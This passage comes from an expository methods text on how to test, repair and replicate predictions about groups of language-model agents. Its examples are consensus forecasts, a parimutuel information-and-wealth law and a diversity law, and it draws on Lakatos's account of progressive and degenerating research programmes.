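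The diagnosis also weakened the evidence from a prediction that had passed. In a further 300 groups, Fukushima compared two rules, one in which a message's influence shrinks as the inbox grows and one in which it stays constant. With the original field, only the shrinking rule implied wrong consensus. Wrong consensus then occurred in at least 97% of the groups that started with few correct agents. With each claim's own field, however, both rules imply wrong consensus for most claims. The results still fit the shrinking rule better, but they no longer exclude the constant one.

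### Repairs that make new predictions

Fukushima corrected the fields after seeing the results, so the corrected theory's success on the same groups is weak evidence. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1970) proposed judging such repairs by assessing a series of theories instead of a single one. A series is *progressive* if each new version predicts facts that the previous one did not and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate failures.

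The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that scientists usually protect a *hard core* of central claims and change the auxiliary assumptions around it. For example, Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Astronomers never found an unseen body that would explain the error, as Neptune had explained the error in Uranus's predicted orbit. They still kept the theory until Einstein's replaced it, and Lakatos thought they were right to.

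He even wrote that "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." Fukushima's prediction can still be called refuted, because the verdict on a registered claim follows from its terms and can be given at once. Whether to abandon the approach behind the claim is a separate decision, which can wait until there is a better approach.

The core of Fukushima's approach is that measurements on one agent, together with the amount agents read, determine what a group will do. He gave up the assumption that a field measured on some claims applies to others. This repair narrowed the theory, which can no longer forecast debates about claims nobody has measured. The repair is therefore worth little unless it also leads to successful new predictions.

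One new test examined why the groups made errors. Most of the original claims were false, so agents might have been attracted to false content, or they might have tended to affirm whatever a claim said. The model's stored knowledge might also have pulled them towards an answer. Before collecting new data, Fukushima recorded, again in a local file and not a public registry, what each explanation predicted if he reversed the wording. For instance, "Sea level rise is decelerating" became "Sea level rise is *not* decelerating". If content or stored knowledge decided the outcome, groups would keep the same view of sea level rise and reject the new sentence.

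Instead, 98% to 100% of agents ended up affirming each of the four reworded claims, which was now the correct answer, although groups had mostly affirmed the originals too. This is a progressive step in Lakatos's sense, because the rival explanations ruled out the result in advance. Its scope is narrow, because Fukushima's second model, Qwen3 8B, did not generally favour affirmation, and he found no such bias in single agents based on Llama 3.3 70B.

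In Fukushima's test with Qwen3 8B, the theory's predictions matched the results in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima measured single agents on 20 new claims, chose eight of them by a registered rule, and ran 256 groups at two levels of reading. For each claim and level, the theory predicted whether the group could settle on either answer and, if so, what share of agents had to start with the correct answer for the group to settle on it.

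Matching 15 conditions is weaker evidence for the theory than its predictions of the starting shares, since a forecaster who always predicted two possible outcomes would have matched 11. The predicted starting shares missed the observed ones by 0.04 on average. The observed shares ranged from about 0.01 to 0.62, so the best single guess for all of them would have missed by 0.15 on average.

However, only the rule for choosing the claims was registered. Fukushima later recomputed the predictions with his final estimation method, which changed the predicted type of outcome in one condition. His earlier predictions could therefore have matched in 14, 15 or 16 conditions.

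He still regards the original idea, that wrong consensus disappears when agents read less, as unconfirmed. An earlier set of Qwen3 8B groups did show this pattern on one reworded claim. With four of 32 agents correct at the start, nine of ten groups reached the wrong answer when agents read about eight messages, and none of ten did when they read about 5.5. The repaired theory reproduces this change, but the evidence comes from one claim, and the calculation came after the runs.

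A successful second test can also leave the cause of the first failure open, as Wu and Xiao's amended gossip test did.

### A narrow pass for a betting law

Qian's prediction about information and wealth met its registered criterion because its largest error was 0.0457, below the allowed 0.05. The prediction concerns *parimutuel* betting, in which all stakes go into a pool and the winners divide it in proportion to their stakes on the winning outcome.

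Suppose agents A and B each have one credit to bet on a coin toss. A has seen the coin and puts everything on heads. B knows nothing and puts half a credit on each side. The coin shows heads, so the 1.5 credits on heads share a pool of 2. A receives 1.33 credits and B 0.67, so A's growth factor is twice B's. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is also the amount of information in a coin toss, measured in *nats*.

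In general, let $G$ be an agent's average logarithmic growth per round and $I$ its *claimed information*, a measure of how far its stated probabilities depart from the starting odds. The law is

$$G_a - G_b = I_a - I_b$$

The payout odds are the same for both agents, so they cancel from the difference on the left. If both agents state exactly the right probabilities and bet accordingly, the law follows by algebra and cannot fail. Qian acknowledges this, and argues that the law becomes an empirical prediction once real agents state the probabilities.

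The prediction can fail if an agent is overconfident. Suppose A sees the coin through a sensor that is right 90% of the time. If A states 90%, it claims 0.368 nats and gains 0.368 on B per round. If it states 99%, it claims 0.637 nats but gains only 0.224, an error of 0.41. Against an uninformed B, A could state anything from about 88% to 92% and stay within the margin of 0.05. The prediction therefore tests *calibration*, meaning whether stated probabilities match the actual ones.

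But even as a test of calibration, the test was unlikely to refute the prediction. In each of the four set-ups, all the agents received equally informative signals, so the correct difference was zero for every pair. Errors that the agents shared would have cancelled out. The agents' claims differed in only one set-up, where one agent claimed 1.301 nats and the other two claimed 1.386. The difference in growth was off from this 0.085 gap by 0.0457, more than half the gap.

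Qian also compared the error with the limit without putting an interval around the error. He averaged 12 replies to each question, so some sampling error remains, and the error differed from the limit by only 0.0043. If the rule had required the whole interval to lie inside the band, the verdict might have been undecided.

No agent placed a bet in this test either, since Qian calculated the winnings from the stated probabilities. Agents did bet in the live market, and one prediction failed there. Two agents with identical signals should have ended with nearly equal wealth in at least four of five markets, but they did so in only two of the four he could score. He attributes the failure to agents staking everything at once, which gave a single unlucky bet lasting effects. An agent that knows one of three coin tosses should spread its stake over the four outcomes that remain possible, so the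 agents seem not to have bet in line with what they knew. The main test could not have detected this.

One of Qian's other predictions was that no group's growth could exceed the total information in the three coin tosses, 2.079 nats. No set of replies could have broken this limit, because growth is measured relative to starting odds of one in eight and nobody can assign an outcome a probability above 100%. A better test used two signals that reveal nothing about a coin toss separately but determine it together. An agent shown both could have missed the connection, but it recovered 0.621 of the possible 0.693 nats, well above the registered minimum of 0.347.

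### A law whose conditions never arose

Qian's second law concerned 20 agents choosing among 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15. Every agent saw the payouts. A reward rose to a peak of $12g$ at position 12, a competing bonus of $\gamma$ was available only at position 0, and agents earned a little extra for standing with their neighbours. The law predicts the group's average distance $D$ from position 0:

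$$D \propto \frac{Vg}{\gamma}$$

$V$ is the variance of the agents' positions, which Qian treats as the diversity of their goals. If the law held and $V$ stayed the same, doubling the bonus would halve the distance.

The derivation assumes that random variation keeps the agents spread out, so before the runs Qian required a variance of at least 5.31, a quarter of the value for agents scattered evenly over all positions. He tested nine combinations of $g$ and $\gamma$ in eight runs each, and at least six had to qualify, but none did. In all 72 runs the agents gathered close together. The highest variance was 4.85 and the median was 0.00.

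The agents usually gathered near the larger payout. When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, every agent stood at position 0. Otherwise, most groups settled around position 12. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven groups ended up near the reward and one near the bonus.

The right verdict here is "not tested", because the law as registered covers only groups that stay spread out. Without that condition on variance, the result might be called a refutation, since the law gives a distance near zero when $V$ is near zero, yet many groups ended about 12 positions away. The floor of 5.31 appears in the public log of changes before the runs, which is evidence that Qian did not choose it to avoid a refutation.

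He could have foreseen the problem from a pilot with a bonus and no reward, in which the average position was exactly 0 in all four groups. Since 0 is the lowest position, every agent must have been at 0, with no variance. The pilot tested whether agents responded to the payouts, but not whether their positions still varied when they did.

The decision rule also did not cover the case where no combination qualified. Another prediction, about whether changing the reward or the bonus has more effect, used a noise threshold calculated from the qualifying combinations. There were none, so the threshold could not be calculated, and Qian reported the result as inconclusive instead of inventing a new threshold. Trying out the rule on made-up data that included this case would have exposed the gap.

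### When "not tested" becomes an evasion

Like a claim that fits every outcome, a claim that nobody manages to test can't be refuted. Before his third attempt to test the law, Qian had tried twice with a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. In the first attempt, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish from the noise. In the second, the agents scattered almost evenly and did not respond to the payouts. After the third, he declared the law "retired, not falsified", and he now defends it only as mathematics.

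That is a reasonable response to three verdicts of "untested", but Qian also concludes that the conditions for the law appear not to exist in any population of language-model agents tested so far. He tested only two models, a very small one whose agents were too scattered and a very capable one whose agents were too concentrated, which could equally be a reason to try a model in between. He also mentions giving agents different objectives as another way to keep a group spread out, although he would count that as a test of a modified theory.

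Lakatos found a similar danger in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his discussion of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. Under the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2, but a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 4. A defender can restrict the formula to "normal" solids, which excludes the hollow cube. But if defenders keep adding exclusions, the formula may end up applying only to the solids for which it holds, which would make it true by definition.

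A scope condition has the same effect if it depends on the outcome. Qian's rule came close to this. It required enough variance, but it also excluded any combination whose average position, the quantity the law predicts, was above 10 or exactly 0. The second exclusion made no difference here because the variance requirement had already excluded all nine combinations. In another experiment, such a rule could discard results that contradict a law and keep those that agree with it.

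Calling a prediction "not tested" because a condition was not met is an evasion if the author added the condition after seeing the result, or would have ignored it had the result been favourable. It is also an evasion if the author keeps recommending decisions based on the untested claim. A registration can guard against this by stating how the experimenter will measure each condition separately from the outcome, and how many attempts can fail to meet the conditions before the author withdraws the claim.

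### Repeating a test after the model has changed

Other researchers may want to check a verdict after the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. What they should keep the same depends on what they want to learn. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, distinguish checks by whether they hold fixed the model, the data or both. For agent groups, the options are:

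| Check | Hold fixed | Vary | A mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | The stored replies | The analysis code | A mistake in the original analysis |
| Rerun | The model, prompts, network and decision rule | The random draws | A lucky original result or an unnoticed difference |
| New cases | The model and procedure | The topics or networks | A claim that is narrower than its author stated |
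| New model | The procedure, the decision rule and the method of deriving the prediction | The model, and with it the measurements and the predicted value | A method that does not carry over to the new model |

Once a closed model is no longer available, only the first and last of these checks are possible. Qian stored every reply, so anyone can recompute his results without paying for new queries. But reanalysing stored replies is different from generating new ones, as Itkin points out about his own archive. If Qian's agents did well by luck, any reanalysis will use the same lucky replies.

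An open-weight model makes a proper rerun possible. Before starting the first world of the ten-world study, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, the researchers recorded hashes of the model's weights and the software that ran it. They did not run GPT models, partly because outsiders cannot pin those models to an exact version in this way.

A researcher who switches to a new model should reuse the method of prediction but not the predicted number. Fukushima's forecast of 6.4 messages was for agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, so a team that saw it fail on another model would learn little about his method. The team should instead measure single agents based on the new model, calculate a new forecast, and register it before running the groups.

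The same applies if a model has drifted but kept the same name, as in Wu and Xiao's experiments. But if repeated single-agent measurements closely match the stored ones, the original forecast still applies, and a failure counts against it.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual worlds turn out differently. Suppose groups reached consensus in 18 of 20 worlds originally and in 14 of 20 in the rerun. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 24% of the time, so the rerun neither contradicts the original nor shows that the two agree. Showing agreement would require an equivalence test with more worlds.

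Researchers can also mistake a change in the procedure for a change in the model. Downes (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published naming game with a different model and varied details that someone repeating the study might get wrong. One instruction, easy to miss in the original paper, was to answer as an outside observer rather than as a player. Without it, the share of runs that settled on the word agents individually preferred rose from 35% to 100%. A team that missed this instruction might have attributed the difference to the new model.

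Such mistakes are hard to avoid if researchers have only the paper to work from. Downes reviewed 28 published simulations and found that they left the details of building prompts and reading replies undetermined in 77% of cases. None fully specified its main call to the language model. Anyone replicating a simulation on a new model should therefore start from the original code, or try each plausible reading of the paper and report all the results.
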